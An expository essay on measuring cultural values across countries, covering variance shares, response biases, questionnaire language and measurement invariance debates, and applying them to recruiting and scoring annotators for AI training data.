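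There is no agreed threshold for how much of the variance in values must lie between groups before values count as cultural. *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* therefore uses personality as a benchmark, arguing that culture does not determine personality. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language accounted for 7% to 17% of the variance in value dimensions and 3% to 12% of the variance in personality dimensions. The study reports that the shares for values were not significantly larger.

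That is weaker evidence of equality than the sample size suggests, because the effective sample for this question is closer to 31 than to 144,857. If the language groups are treated as a sample of all languages, the 17% share has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points, and the analysis could easily miss a real difference between values and personality. The safer conclusion is that language accounted for less than a fifth of the variance in every value dimension in this sample.

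The agreement may also be partly due to how abstract the questions are. *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"* reports on a survey of 8,883 people, almost all college students, in 33 countries, with items from nearly 50 different measures. The largest differences were in religion, everyday norms, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism, rather than in values. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* analyses 243 variables from 147,260 people in 88 countries and finds a similar pattern. Religious values, sexuality, social capital and beliefs about out-groups varied strongly, while economic values and the qualities people want in children varied less. Two countries could thus agree that family loyalty matters a great deal and still disagree about whether the eldest child must take over the family business.

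### Whether nations are real cultural units

If most of the variance lies within countries, perhaps researchers should stop comparing countries. Taras and colleagues argued in 2016 against equating country with culture. Ralston, Russell and colleagues (2022), in *Are societal-level values still relevant measures in the twenty-first century businessworld?*, cite them among a growing number of scholars who want to measure work values in individuals.

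Ralston and colleagues sorted 9,147 businesspeople from 39 societies into ten clusters by their scores on five work values, after removing the effects of age and gender. Only Austria was close to homogeneous, with 85% of its businesspeople in one cluster. In the other societies, the largest share in any one cluster was 32%, in Chile. In a second analysis, people's own values predicted their behaviour at work much better than their society's values did.

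The Austrian result looks like a fault in the data. The cluster had 88 members, all Austrian, although the sample also included 201 Germans and 373 Swiss. If the cluster reflected a national culture, it is hard to believe that none of the German or Swiss respondents would fall into it even by chance.

The rest of the result is sound, but it is weaker evidence against grouping people's values by nation than it appears. The method divides people into ten clusters whether or not there are natural gaps between them, so it will split any society whose members differ at all across clusters. It is better to compare each country with the whole sample. One cluster held 30% of the South Koreans and 13% of everyone, a considerable difference.

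Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *On "Nationology"*, defend the use of nations as units for studying culture. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences among individuals are irrelevant. They compare national culture to a gravitational field that draws people towards a central tendency, while other influences pull them elsewhere. After averaging World Values Survey responses by town or region, they find that nations account for most of the remaining variance. Ethnic, linguistic, religious and other social categories add a negligible amount to what nations explain.

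Averaging produces much of the first result by itself. Suppose 10% of the variance in a value lies between nations, 2% between towns in the same nation, and 88% between people in the same town. With 100 respondents per town, the personal part of the variance in town averages shrinks from 88 to 0.88, and the nation's share becomes:

10 / (10 + 2 + 0.88) ≈ 78%

Averaging people's answers by town raises the nation's share of the variance without changing anyone's values. Averaging over random groups of 100 compatriots instead would have raised it further, to about 92%. A large share after averaging is therefore not evidence that nations strongly shape their members. It does show that towns within a nation resemble one another much more than nations do, which would not be the case if national borders were culturally arbitrary.

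The second result is more informative, but languages and religions overlap with nations. If the calculation includes nations first, it attributes any shared variation to nations. For example, speaking Japanese explains little more once Japan is in the model. Still, many nations contain several religions, so religion would have added something if it made a large difference within them.

Surveys that put different questions to different people decades apart rank countries in much the same order, which further confirms that country averages are more than noise. *Online Supplementary Materials for "Individualism-Collectivism"* compares five sets of country scores for individualism or related dimensions in 37 countries. Hofstede's scores, from IBM employees around 1970, correlate at 0.79 with Schwartz's scores for autonomy versus embeddedness and at 0.74 with a newer index by Minkov. Across all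 pairs of measures, the correlations range from 0.70 to 0.92.

Countries can account for a small share of the variance in values even when some of their averages differ widely, because the share depends on typical countries, while comparisons often involve extreme ones. If the intraclass correlation is 0.10, country averages have a standard deviation of √0.10, or about 0.32, measured in standard deviations of persons worldwide. Among 60 countries with normally distributed averages, the gap between the highest and the lowest should be about 4.6 times that, or almost 1.5 standard deviations of persons. Only about 6% of people in the lowest country would score above the average of the highest. The gap between two countries picked at random would usually be small.

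Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, attribute much of the confusion to two research traditions with different goals. One studies how culture shapes individuals' minds, and the other, which Hofstede pioneered, compares societies. The distinction is fair, although several of the co-authors defend using nations as units of analysis.

### Choosing dimensions and recruiting by country

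Labels on requests and replies should come from a list of individual values, because a reply expresses something that a person might want or reject. Schwartz's orientations are suited to describing the countries from which a developer recruited. The comparison by Fischer and colleagues gives an auditor some support for using one list for both purposes, provided that the auditor checks for items, such as humility, that are closely related to different values at the individual and country levels.

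Most populations rank benevolence above power, so the same preference among a dataset's annotators reveals little about whose values the dataset contains. A departure from the usual order, such as ranking tradition above self-direction, is more informative, as is how annotators rank conformity. Countries differ most over religion, sexuality and family roles, so a taxonomy of broad values alone will make cultures look more alike than their answers to concrete requests would be. Separate labels for those subjects would help, even though many of the differences concern norms and attitudes rather than values in the strict sense.

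Nationality is useful for sampling mainly because it helps developers avoid the bias of recruiting from a single country. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the worldwide average of a value with an intraclass correlation of 0.10. Spreading 1,000 annotators over all countries in proportion to population improves precision only modestly, making the estimate as precise as one from 1,111 annotators drawn at random from the whole world. But if all 1,000 come from a country that scores one standard deviation above the average country, the estimate will be too high by 0.32 standard deviations of individual scores. That is ten times the random error of a worldwide sample of the same size, and hiring more annotators in the same country won't reduce it.

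Knowing which country people live in also helps to find those with uncommon priorities. With the same intraclass correlation, about 15% of people in a country one standard deviation above the average on a value would be in the world's top tenth on that value, compared with about 5% in a country one standard deviation below. A developer short of annotators who care strongly about tradition could save a good deal of effort by recruiting in a country that scores high on it. Most people there would still fall outside the top tenth, so the developer would have to ask recruits about their values before counting them as traditional.

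## Biases in how people answer value questionnaires

When a developer asks recruits how important tradition is to them, their ratings depend partly on how readily they agree with statements, whom they compare themselves with, how they want to appear and which language they are answering in. These influences differ between countries, so they can make average values appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

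### Agreeing, extreme and middle answers

Response styles are habits in how people use an answer scale, regardless of a question's content. Acquiescent respondents tend to agree, extreme respondents choose the ends of the scale, and midpoint respondents choose the middle. Someone who agrees with nearly every statement will seem to value both independence and obedience.

Harzing (2017), in *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, summarises her 2006 survey of 26 countries. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the midpoint most often. People in Southern Europe and most of Latin America agreed more than people in Northern and Western Europe. Acquiescence was also higher in countries that score high on power distance and collectivism. Those scores come from questionnaires too, so it is hard to tell whether culture causes acquiescence or acquiescence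 partly shapes the scores.

One simple remedy is a longer scale. *Rating versus ranking* (Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues, 2009) compared two surveys of business students in 16 countries. Undergraduates rated features of their ideal job on a 5-point scale, and MBA students rated a longer list on a 7-point scale. The last column of the table gives the fall in the F-value, a statistic that compares differences between countries with differences within them.

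| Answers | 5-point scale | 7-point scale | Fall in country differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 21.2% | 13.2% | 69% |
| Either end | 28.2% | 23.2% | 43% |
| Agreeing side | 67.9% | 71.5% | 28% |
| Disagreeing side | 10.3% | 14.6% | 34% |

The longer scale helped most with midpoint answers, less with extreme answers and least with agreement. The drop in the share of extreme answers is modest, since even random answering would have lowered that share from 40% to 29%.

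The 68% on the agreeing side partly reflects real opinion, because the students were rating things most people want, like high earnings and friendly colleagues. A researcher who calculates a response style from the same questions that measure the values can't separate habit from opinion. Adding many unrelated questions would help but would make the questionnaire longer.

### Centring Schwartz's ratings

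The usual correction for Schwartz's scales is within-person centring, which subtracts each person's average rating from all of that person's scores. Suppose two people rate security, benevolence and self-direction:

| | Ratings | Average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5.5, 5.0, 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Second person | 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |

Researchers can't tell from the ratings alone whether the first person cares more about all three values or simply uses higher numbers. Centring may therefore have removed a real difference in intensity rather than a scale habit.

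Centred scores are also relative, so a person's score on one value depends on their answers about the others. Suppose two people rate three values, and both rate security 5. The first rates the other two values 5, and the second rates them 2. Their centred scores for security are 0 and +2. An auditor who forgot about the centring would report that the second person values security more.

Centring each person's ratings on their own mean doesn't remove an extreme response style, the tendency to use the ends of the scale. One person's ratings of 6, 4 and 2 become +2, 0 and −2, while another's ratings of 5, 4 and 3 become +1, 0 and −1. Dividing by each person's spread would make the two sets equal, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly the two people prefer one value to another.

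Centring also affects correlations. If k centred scores add up to zero for every person and have equal variances, their average correlation must be −1/(k − 1). That is −0.50 for three values and −0.11 for ten, so a short list will make values appear to conflict because of the method. Centring can also remove real differences between people when the list is short or lopsided. If most of the items are about family, a family-minded person will have a high average, and subtracting it will remove some of that devotion as if it were a habit of using high numbers.

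### Comparing oneself with compatriots

The reference-group effect could distort ratings of duty if people judge themselves against their compatriots. Ratings of height could be distorted in the same way. A man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall may rate himself as tall in a country where the average man is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may rate himself as short where the average is 6 feet, so the shorter man could score higher.

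In 1997 Peng, Nisbett and Wong compared value ratings by Chinese and American respondents with the predictions of experts on the two cultures. The ratings explained almost none of the variation in the experts' predictions, but answers to concrete scenarios agreed with the predictions. The possible explanations they proposed included the reference-group effect and a tendency for people to value what they lack. The second would explain why Singaporean Chinese rated "choosing own goals" higher than Americans did.

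Five years later, Heine, Lehman and colleagues tested the effect directly in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* They recruited 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada, so everyone knew both cultures. Participants rated statements about independence and interdependence (attention to relationships and obligations) three times, once in the ordinary form, once with "compared to most Japanese" added, and once with "compared to most North Americans" added.

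On the ordinary form of the questionnaire, the Canadians scored higher than the Japanese on independence, and the two groups did not differ significantly on interdependence. When participants compared themselves with people from the other culture, the Canadians were clearly more independent and the Japanese clearly more interdependent. When they compared themselves with their own compatriots, the Canadians scored higher on interdependence.

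These comparisons could reflect stereotypes of the other country, so Heine and colleagues also reanalysed ordinary ratings from earlier studies. European-Canadians scored higher on independence and lower on interdependence than Asian-Canadians, and Japanese people who had lived in the West differed in the same way from those who had not. But Canadians as a whole scored higher than Japanese people on both scales. Acquiescence could explain this, since Japanese respondents rarely agree, but it doesn't explain why the expected contrast appeared within each country and not between them.

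Personality research provides similar evidence. According to *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, behavioural and demographic predictors of conscientiousness correlated strongly with perceptions of national character, but not with self-reports.

Kusano and Jami (2025), in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, dispute that the effect distorts comparisons between countries. In three international datasets, people in richer countries rated their own social and economic status higher. If people had compared themselves only with their compatriots, this correlation should not have appeared.

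This is good evidence against a complete reference-group effect, but not against a partial one. If people discounted half of the gap between their country and the rest of the world, average ratings would still rise with national wealth, but less steeply. People may also have a clearer idea of what counts as rich abroad than of what counts as dutiful.

These biases do not undermine every cross-national result. Fischer and Schwartz found broad agreement on values and ruled out two possible sources of it: response styles and the reference-group effect, which can make countries look falsely alike. The order of a country's priorities is also fairly reliable in principle, because a habit of giving high ratings raises benevolence and power together. A small gap between two countries on one value is much more likely to be a product of bias.

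The main remedy is to ask about something concrete. An answer like "at least twice a day" depends less on local standards than "strongly agree" does. But a concrete question covers less of the value. How often people phone their parents is only one sign of family duty, and a poor one for people who live with them.

### Wanting to look good

Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. Unlike acquiescence, it depends on the content of the question. A person might exaggerate their concern for others and play down a wish to be rich.

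*Replication Index's Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality (2020)* describes a closely related problem, halo bias, in which people rate themselves favourably on many traits at once. This bias strongly affected Americans' self-ratings. After a statistical correction, Japanese respondents scored higher than Americans on conscientiousness, extraversion and openness to experience, and lower on neuroticism and agreeableness. The correction treats whatever the flattering answers have in common as bias, so it would also remove a real difference if people in one country did have more of all the admired traits.

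In value surveys, social desirability bias is hard to tell apart from acquiescence. Vauclair, Fischer and colleagues (*What Kinds of Value Motives Guide People in Their Moral Attitudes?*, 2015) gave 1,456 students in eight countries one of two versions of Schwartz's survey. Students who gave higher ratings across all the values also judged acts such as divorce and abortion more harshly, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.25. The researchers suggest that either bias could explain this.

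In the second version, however, the students' average rating correlated at −0.34 with a preference for openness to change (such as self-direction) over conservation (such as tradition and conformity). Removing the average to correct for bias may therefore also remove real differences in values. This is a particular problem for conformity, because people who value it have a reason to give approved answers.

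### The language of the questionnaire

Bilingual people may answer differently in their second language. One explanation is cultural accommodation, in which using a language brings to mind the values of the people who speak it. Another is that people feel less sure of themselves in a foreign language and choose more neutral answers.

Harzing (2004), in *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, gave students in 14 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language. Local collaborators distributed the two versions as randomly as they could. She compared each country's native-language answers with those of British students on six cultural orientations, and found differences in 51 of 84 comparisons. In 25 of those 51, the English-language answers also differed significantly from the native-language answers, and in 23 of the 25 they shifted towards the British ones.

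The selection exaggerates this result somewhat. Some of the 51 gaps were large partly by chance, so a second group from the same country would tend to answer more like the British students whichever language it used. But more neutral questions, about reasons for choosing a course, were selected in the same way, and language made a difference in only 5 of 21 comparisons. This makes it more likely that language affected the answers about values.

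Harzing and colleagues' later surveys also suggest that English questionnaires make countries look more alike than native-language ones do. With English questionnaires, the F-values for country differences were 46% lower on the 5-point scale and 32% lower on the 7-point scale.

The usual correction is to translate the questionnaire, have someone else translate it back, and compare the result with the original. This is expensive, and translation can still change the scale. Harzing and colleagues cite a study that estimated the strength of "good" at 74 and "very good" at 87 in English, but 91 and 101 for their Japanese equivalents. Even a careful translation therefore needs a test of measurement invariance, which checks whether the scale relates to the underlying value in the same way in each group.

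### Ranking, forced choice and anchoring vignettes

Some question formats keep response styles out of the data. In a ranking, each person can put only one option first, so nobody can agree more than anyone else. Harzing and colleagues gave the MBA students workplace scenarios, such as one in which a superior makes a technical mistake in front of clients. The students ranked the best three of seven possible responses.

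The ranked answers grouped countries in familiar ways, with the United States closest to Ireland and Canada. In the ratings, the countries closest to it included Malaysia and Thailand. However, the students ranked responses to management problems and rated features of jobs, so the topic may explain part of the contrast. Language also affected the rankings. English forms reduced country differences by 31%, about the same as for the 7-point ratings, although the reduction was significant for far fewer individual items.

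Best-worst scaling is a form of forced choice that is easier than ranking a long list. In *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, Lee, Soutar and Louviere showed 404 Australians eleven short lists of values and asked them to pick the most and least important in each. To score a value, they subtracted the number of times a person picked it as least important from the number of times that person picked it as most important, then divided the difference by the number of times it appeared. Another 202 people completed Schwartz's ordinary survey.

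Benevolence came first and power last in both groups. The best-worst scores reproduced the order of Schwartz's circle with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.73 for the raw ratings. The survey version with the best-worst task also took 12 minutes less on average.

The best-worst format may not explain all of the improvement, because Lee and colleagues represented each value with only the three items that had worked most reliably in earlier studies, while the ordinary survey used 57 items. Centred ratings also did about as well as best-worst scores in matching values to the behaviours they should predict. All the respondents were Australian, so the study couldn't test whether the method improves comparisons between countries.

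Like centring, forced choice removes information about how strongly a person holds values overall, so someone who cares deeply about every value can give the same answers as someone who cares about none. The scores also sum to a constant, which complicates factor analysis and regression.

Anchoring vignettes keep the rating scale but add a common reference point. Respondents rate themselves and then rate one or more fictional people on the same scale. Suppose two people rate their own sense of family duty as 4. Both then read about a woman who visits her parents every month and turns down a job abroad to stay near them. The first rates her 3 and the second 5. Relative to the woman in the vignette, the first person reports more family duty and the second less, even though both rated themselves 4.

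Anchoring vignettes, which ask people to rate a fictional person as well as themselves, can correct for both response styles and local standards, and unlike ranking they allow someone to score high on every value. But they assume that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the fictional person, and that everyone understands the story alike. If people in different countries read different motives into monthly visits, the visits may seem devoted in one country and neglectful in another, and the ratings would then reflect those readings rather than differences in how people use the scale. Vignettes for every value would also make a long questionnaire much longer.

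### What a person values and what society expects

Respondents can take a question about "important values" to be about what matters to them personally or about what society expects of them. Vauclair and colleagues separated these two meanings by having each student rate the same values on two scales. The personal scale ran from "unimportant to me" to "important to me", and the prescriptive scale ran from a free choice to something society expected of the student.

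On average, students rated openness to change above conservation in their own values, by 0.40 and 0.60 points in the two versions of the survey, but rated conservation higher in society's expectations, by 0.75 and 0.98 points.

Personal and prescriptive scores for openness over conservation were almost unrelated among individual students, with correlations of 0.13 and −0.01, but the correlations between countries were 0.85 and 0.67. Countries where students personally favoured openness more tended to be those where students felt more expected to favour it, but individual students' views of what society expected did little to predict their own values.

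The country correlations are uncertain. Vauclair and colleagues mark both as highly significant, but their calculation treats each student as a separate case. With only eight countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, and only the first does. The prescriptive scale is also slightly odd, because a low rating means that society leaves the matter to the individual, not that it disapproves.

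An annotator asked which bakery reply is better could give their own view or the view they think their community holds. One who would personally take the design job might still pick the reply about talking to the father, because people at home would consider that right. A developer who wants both judgments has to ask for them separately.

### What matched samples leave out

Matched samples, such as teachers in every country, help researchers avoid mistaking differences in education or occupation for differences in culture. Hofstede illustrates the need for them with a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa, who gave his questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the scores did not match his own for the Arab region. His scores came from 141 responses by IBM employees around 1970, so there was no reason to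 expect a match when both the occupation and the decade were different.

Hofstede considers the comparison among the seven groups of students more or less valid because they were matched. But the matching doesn't account for how they came to study in the Emirates, and students who leave Syria or Egypt for a university there may be unusual in ways that differ by country.

Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, add that the same job can have a different social position in each society. They quote Schwartz's point that well-paid IBM employees probably represent the general population less well in Pakistan or El Salvador than in Switzerland. Matched samples also leave out the variety within a country, so researchers can learn little from them about its subcultures. A developer who hired only English-speaking graduates in every country would have matched annotators, but would learn almost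 nothing about farmers or retired people. Representative samples would include these groups, but would mix cultural differences with differences in age, education and income.

### When people rate model answers

The studies above used questionnaires, so applying their findings to people who rate a model's answers is an inference. Which biases are likely to carry over seems to depend on whether raters score one answer at a time or choose between two.

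| Bias | Scoring single replies | Choosing between two replies |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescent, extreme or midpoint answers | Likely | Mostly removed, but may return if raters can declare a tie or mark how much better one reply is |
| Reference-group effect | Likely for words such as "respectful" | Reduced, because the rater applies one standard to both replies |
| Social desirability | Possible | Possible |
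| Language of the task | Possible | Possible |

Suppose two raters score both bakery replies from 1 to 7. The first gives the family reply 7 and the design-job reply 6, and the second gives them 4 and 2, so both prefer the family reply. But if the developer keeps every reply that scores at least 5 as instruction data, it will keep both replies based on the first rater's scores and neither based on the second's. If generous scoring is more common in some countries, the dataset will contain more of the replies that raters from those countries scored.

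Centring each rater's scores would fix this only if the developer had assigned replies to raters at random. Otherwise, it would unfairly lower the scores of a rater who received better replies. The developer also can't base a correction on published country differences in response style. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) found that these differences change with the format of the question. A more reliable check is to have all raters score the same small set of replies.

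Even when choosing between two replies, a paid rater may pick the one that the company seems to want, and a bilingual rater may choose differently in English than in their other language. Developers can test for a language effect by randomly assigning bilingual raters to make the same comparisons in one language or the other.

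## Whether a value scale measures the same thing in every culture

Few respondents are bilingual, so survey researchers can rarely compare one person's answers in two languages. Instead, they usually look for differences in meaning by testing the answers for measurement invariance. If invariance holds, people who care equally about family duty will answer questions about it the same way on average, whichever country they live in.

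### The measurement model

The usual model treats an answer as a straight-line function of a value that nobody can observe directly:

x = τ + λξ + ε

For one person's answer to one item, the terms are:

- x, the answer, such as 5 on a 7-point scale
- ξ (xi), how strongly the person holds the value
- λ (lambda), the loading, or how much the expected answer rises when ξ rises by one unit
- τ (tau), the intercept, or the expected answer when ξ is zero
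- ε (epsilon), everything else that affected the answer, which averages zero in each group

Each item has its own loading and intercept, which may differ between countries. A vague translation could lower the loading, because answers would depend less on the value. A translation that made a statement sound more extreme could lower the intercept, because equally dutiful people would agree with it less. Researchers distinguish three forms of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

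| Form | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which value | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within countries, such as how much more older people value tradition than younger people do |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Country averages |

The errors average zero, so a country's average answer to an item is τ + λ times its average ξ. If the loadings are equal, the gap between countries A and B is:

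gap in answers = (τ_A − τ_B) + λ × (gap in ξ)

When a researcher subtracts one person's answer from another's, the intercept cancels out if both people are from the same country, because they share it. If they are from different countries, it cancels out only if the two countries' intercepts are equal.

Suppose a questionnaire measures family duty in countries A and B with three items on a 7-point scale. The latent value, ξ, averages 4 in both countries, and every loading is 0.8. Every intercept is 1 except the third item's in country B, which is 0.4 because the translator wrote "must always" for "should".

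| Item | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| I visit my parents often | 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2 | 4.2 |
| I ask my parents before big decisions | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| People should put their parents' wishes first | 4.2 | 0.4 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Average | 4.2 | 4.0 |

Country A appears 0.2 points more dutiful than country B, although the two are equally dutiful. That is a serious error by the standards of value research. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and an intraclass correlation of 0.10, the error is more than 60% of the standard deviation of country averages. A larger sample wouldn't reduce it, because everyone in country B read the same mistranslated sentence.

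Invariance tests can detect this error because one item is out of line with the other two, but they can't detect an error that affects all the items equally. If all three intercepts in country B were 0.6 lower, the answers would look the same as if its average ξ were 0.75 lower. A scale can therefore pass a test of scalar invariance even when people in one country tend to agree with every statement.

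### Running the test

Researchers usually test invariance with multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts. A common rule is that the Comparative Fit Index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, should not fall by more than 0.01 at either step. *Cross-cultural measurement invariance evidence of individualism and collectivism* describes a scale that met this rule among 292 people in the United States and 332 in Mexico, with the index falling from 0.988 to 0.987 and then to 0.983.

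Measurement invariance is much harder to establish across dozens of countries. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested a five-item scale in 72 national groups. Depending on the item, the loadings were invariant in 55 to 69 groups, but the intercepts were invariant in only 38 to 47. Life satisfaction is not a value, and it is arguably easier to ask about than most values.

Because full scalar invariance is so rare, many researchers accept a weaker standard. Partial invariance requires equal loadings and intercepts for only some of the items, and approximate invariance allows small differences. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports that the developers of one popular method first suggested that up to 20% of the loadings and intercepts could show larger differences, and later accepted higher shares. These limits are conventions, so "invariant" can mean different things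 in different abstracts.

### Hofstede's current questionnaire

Hofstede's scales describe countries, so their items should at least go together across countries. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, checked this for three of the six dimensions in the *Values Survey Module 2013*, using answers from 22,863 people in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistent a scale's items are. When all items have the same variance, it depends only on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r̄:

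α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

Each of Hofstede's scales has four items. The usual minimum for alpha is 0.70, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.37.

| | Individualism | Power distance | Indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among countries | 0.04 | −0.71 | 0.31 |
| Average correlation that this implies | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Alpha, female students aged 18 to 28 only | 0.13 | −0.34 | 0.37 |
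| Correlation with published country scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The four individualism items are practically unrelated, and the power distance items tend to correlate negatively with one another, so adding them up cancels much of what they measure. Chance could explain any of the three correlations with the published scores.

The sample is open to objection because almost four-fifths of the respondents were students, with little experience of the bosses and job security that many items cover. To check whether the samples reflected national differences at all, Gerlach and Eriksson compared their respondents' autonomy values with those in the nationally representative World Values Survey. The country averages correlated at 0.65 across 46 countries.

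That is good evidence that the samples were usable for values in general, but weaker evidence that they were usable for questions about work, since a student can have firm views on obedience in children and no idea how much it matters to be consulted by a boss. Hofstede might also have objected that the samples were poorly matched, as he did to an earlier test of this kind. But the results were hardly better for young female students, who were much more alike.

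The revised questions are a more likely cause of the low correlations with Hofstede's scores than changes in the countries since his surveys around 1970, because the new scores also agreed poorly with a meta-analysis of more recent studies, from 2000 to 2010. Those correlations were 0.41 for individualism and 0.14 for power distance. Only one of the four power distance items, about avoiding structures in which people have two bosses, resembles an original item. On its own, it correlated at 0.54 with Hofstede's published scores, far better than the full scale did.

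The published individualism scores agree well with other surveys, so they could be right even if the 2013 questionnaire is faulty. But a developer who gave that questionnaire to annotators would have no good reason to treat the results as scores on Hofstede's dimensions.

### The dispute over the World Values Survey

The argument about the World Values Survey is harder to settle, because its indices have poor internal consistency but predict a great deal. Much of it concerns Christian Welzel's Emancipative Values Index, a successor to the self-expression axis. The index combines twelve items in four groups:

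- autonomy: wanting children to be independent and imaginative rather than obedient
- choice: accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- equality: rejecting the view that men should come first in education, jobs and politics
- voice: giving priority to free speech and to people's say in government, at work and in their communities

In 2016 Alemán and Woods tested this index and the older pair of axes on survey data from 1981 to 2014. They concluded that the scales were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few Western post-industrial societies. But Sokolov (2018) points out in *The Index of Emancipative Values* that their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them represented by one country each, and used a modified version of the index.

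Sokolov then tested the full index in all ten zones and also found it was not comparable. It failed even configural invariance, and every zone had at least one item with a negligible or negative loading. Only the choice items passed an invariance test, which was approximate but covered all the countries in the survey.

Welzel accepts that the items correlate weakly and unevenly, but denies that this matters. One reason is that the index may be formative, meaning that its items define the total instead of reflecting a common cause. Bratt gives the example of alcohol consumption, where adding up units of beer, wine and spirits measures how much people drink even if beer drinkers avoid wine. Similarly, two countries can reach the same total on Welzel's index with different answers. Welzel (2016), in *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, calls this "compositional substitutability" and counts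 measures as equivalent whenever they produce the same outcomes.

Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, add that patterns among countries exist in their own right, even when the items do not converge at all among individuals. They would judge an index mainly by how well it predicts other things. They report that indices of this kind explain 60% to 80% of the differences between about 100 countries in socioeconomic development, cultural legacy and institutional performance. Like Schwartz, they argue that averaging makes up for unreliable individual answers.

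*Non-Invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) later argued that when country averages differ widely, scales with fixed end points produce non-invariance in the tests by arithmetic alone. For example, if half of a country's people say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate at anything up to 1. If only 5% say yes to one question and half say yes to the other, the correlation cannot exceed 0.23. A country where almost everyone rejects abortion will therefore show weak correlations, even if people there understand the question.

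This is a weakness of the tests, but it doesn't explain all of Sokolov's results. Answers bunched at one end of a scale can weaken a positive correlation, but bunching alone should not make it negative. Sokolov also used a method designed for ordered categories, which partly accounts for uneven answers.

The argument from averaging is weaker because averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone in a country shares, such as the effect of a mistranslation. Sokolov points out that when one such error affects several items, it also makes them correlate more strongly across countries than the underlying values do.

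Shared errors can also distort the predictions that Welzel relies on. *The mismeasure of comparability* reports a simulation in which unequal intercepts strengthened a country-level correlation if the bias ran in the same direction as the value, and suppressed it if the bias ran the other way. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, warn that a correlation may be biased even when theory predicts it. The effect was modest in Sokolov's one check on real data. In countries with higher scores on choice, fewer people were willing to fight for their country, and adjusting the scores for measurement error moved the correlation only from −0.50 to −0.44. But the adjustment was possible only for choice, the most comparable part of the index.

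In a 2023 reply to Welzel, Meuleman and colleagues argued that anyone using simple totals must assume that items contain no error and work identically everywhere. They used examples to show that relying on theory alone can produce biased measurements. According to Bratt, however, their evidence against simple totals came from individuals' scores, and they did not address Welzel's distinction between individuals' scores and country averages. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert restated the point about scale end points with a mathematical proof.

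Bratt tested the disputed question of whether country averages can be compared when scalar invariance fails, though with trust instead of values. Full scalar invariance failed in data from 546,954 respondents to the European Social Survey in 39 countries. This made almost no difference to how countries compared, because plain country averages correlated at 0.98 or higher in every survey round with scores adjusted for unequal loadings and intercepts. The plain and adjusted scores sometimes agreed less well over time within a country, and least in Belgium, where they correlated at only 0.79 for political trust. The trust items also had the same basic structure everywhere, so the result does not justify using an index that fails configural invariance.

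The same data revealed a major weakness in the tests. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries replaced interviews with questionnaires that people filled in themselves. Reported trust dropped in those countries and recovered when the interviewers returned. This was probably a change in how people answered, yet the invariance test found slightly fewer irregularities in that round than in the rounds before and after it. Under the measurement model, the change would look like a real loss of trust if the absence of an interviewer lowered all the trust answers by similar amounts.

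So the result of an invariance test does not prove country averages right or wrong. How much a failure matters depends on how the scores are used. Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, trace the demand for invariance to concerns about fairness in high-stakes assessments of individuals, and argue that it rarely suits comparisons of societies. When developers classify individual annotators by their values, their task is closer to assessing individuals than to comparing societies.

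Compositional substitutability is also a problem for alignment data. Suppose people in one country accept abortion but prefer male political leaders, while people in another country hold the opposite views. The two countries could have the same total on Welzel's index and the same quality of democracy, so their totals would be equivalent by his standard. But annotators from the two countries would answer a question about abortion differently. A dataset builder therefore needs separate scores for choice and equality, even if the total predicts the quality of democracy.

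### The short Schwartz scale

The 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire has a better record. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a scoping review, reports that three of the four broad groups into which Schwartz sorts his ten values reached partial scalar invariance: self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), self-enhancement (power and achievement) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Openness to change, which includes self-direction and stimulation, reached only metric invariance. Researchers can therefore compare countries' averages on conservation with some confidence. For openness, they can compare the gap between young and old people across countries, but they can't tell whether one country is more open than another.

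This favourable result applies to four broad groups of values, so it does not show that all ten narrower values are comparable. It also comes largely from Europe, because the 21-item version is used mainly in the European Social Survey. European countries differ less in language, schooling and religion than the World Values Survey's countries do, which may explain some of the contrast between the two surveys. The content of the questions may also contribute. Schwartz's items describe a person's general goals, while World Values Survey questions concern topics such as divorce or women in politics, where laws and current events also affect the answers.

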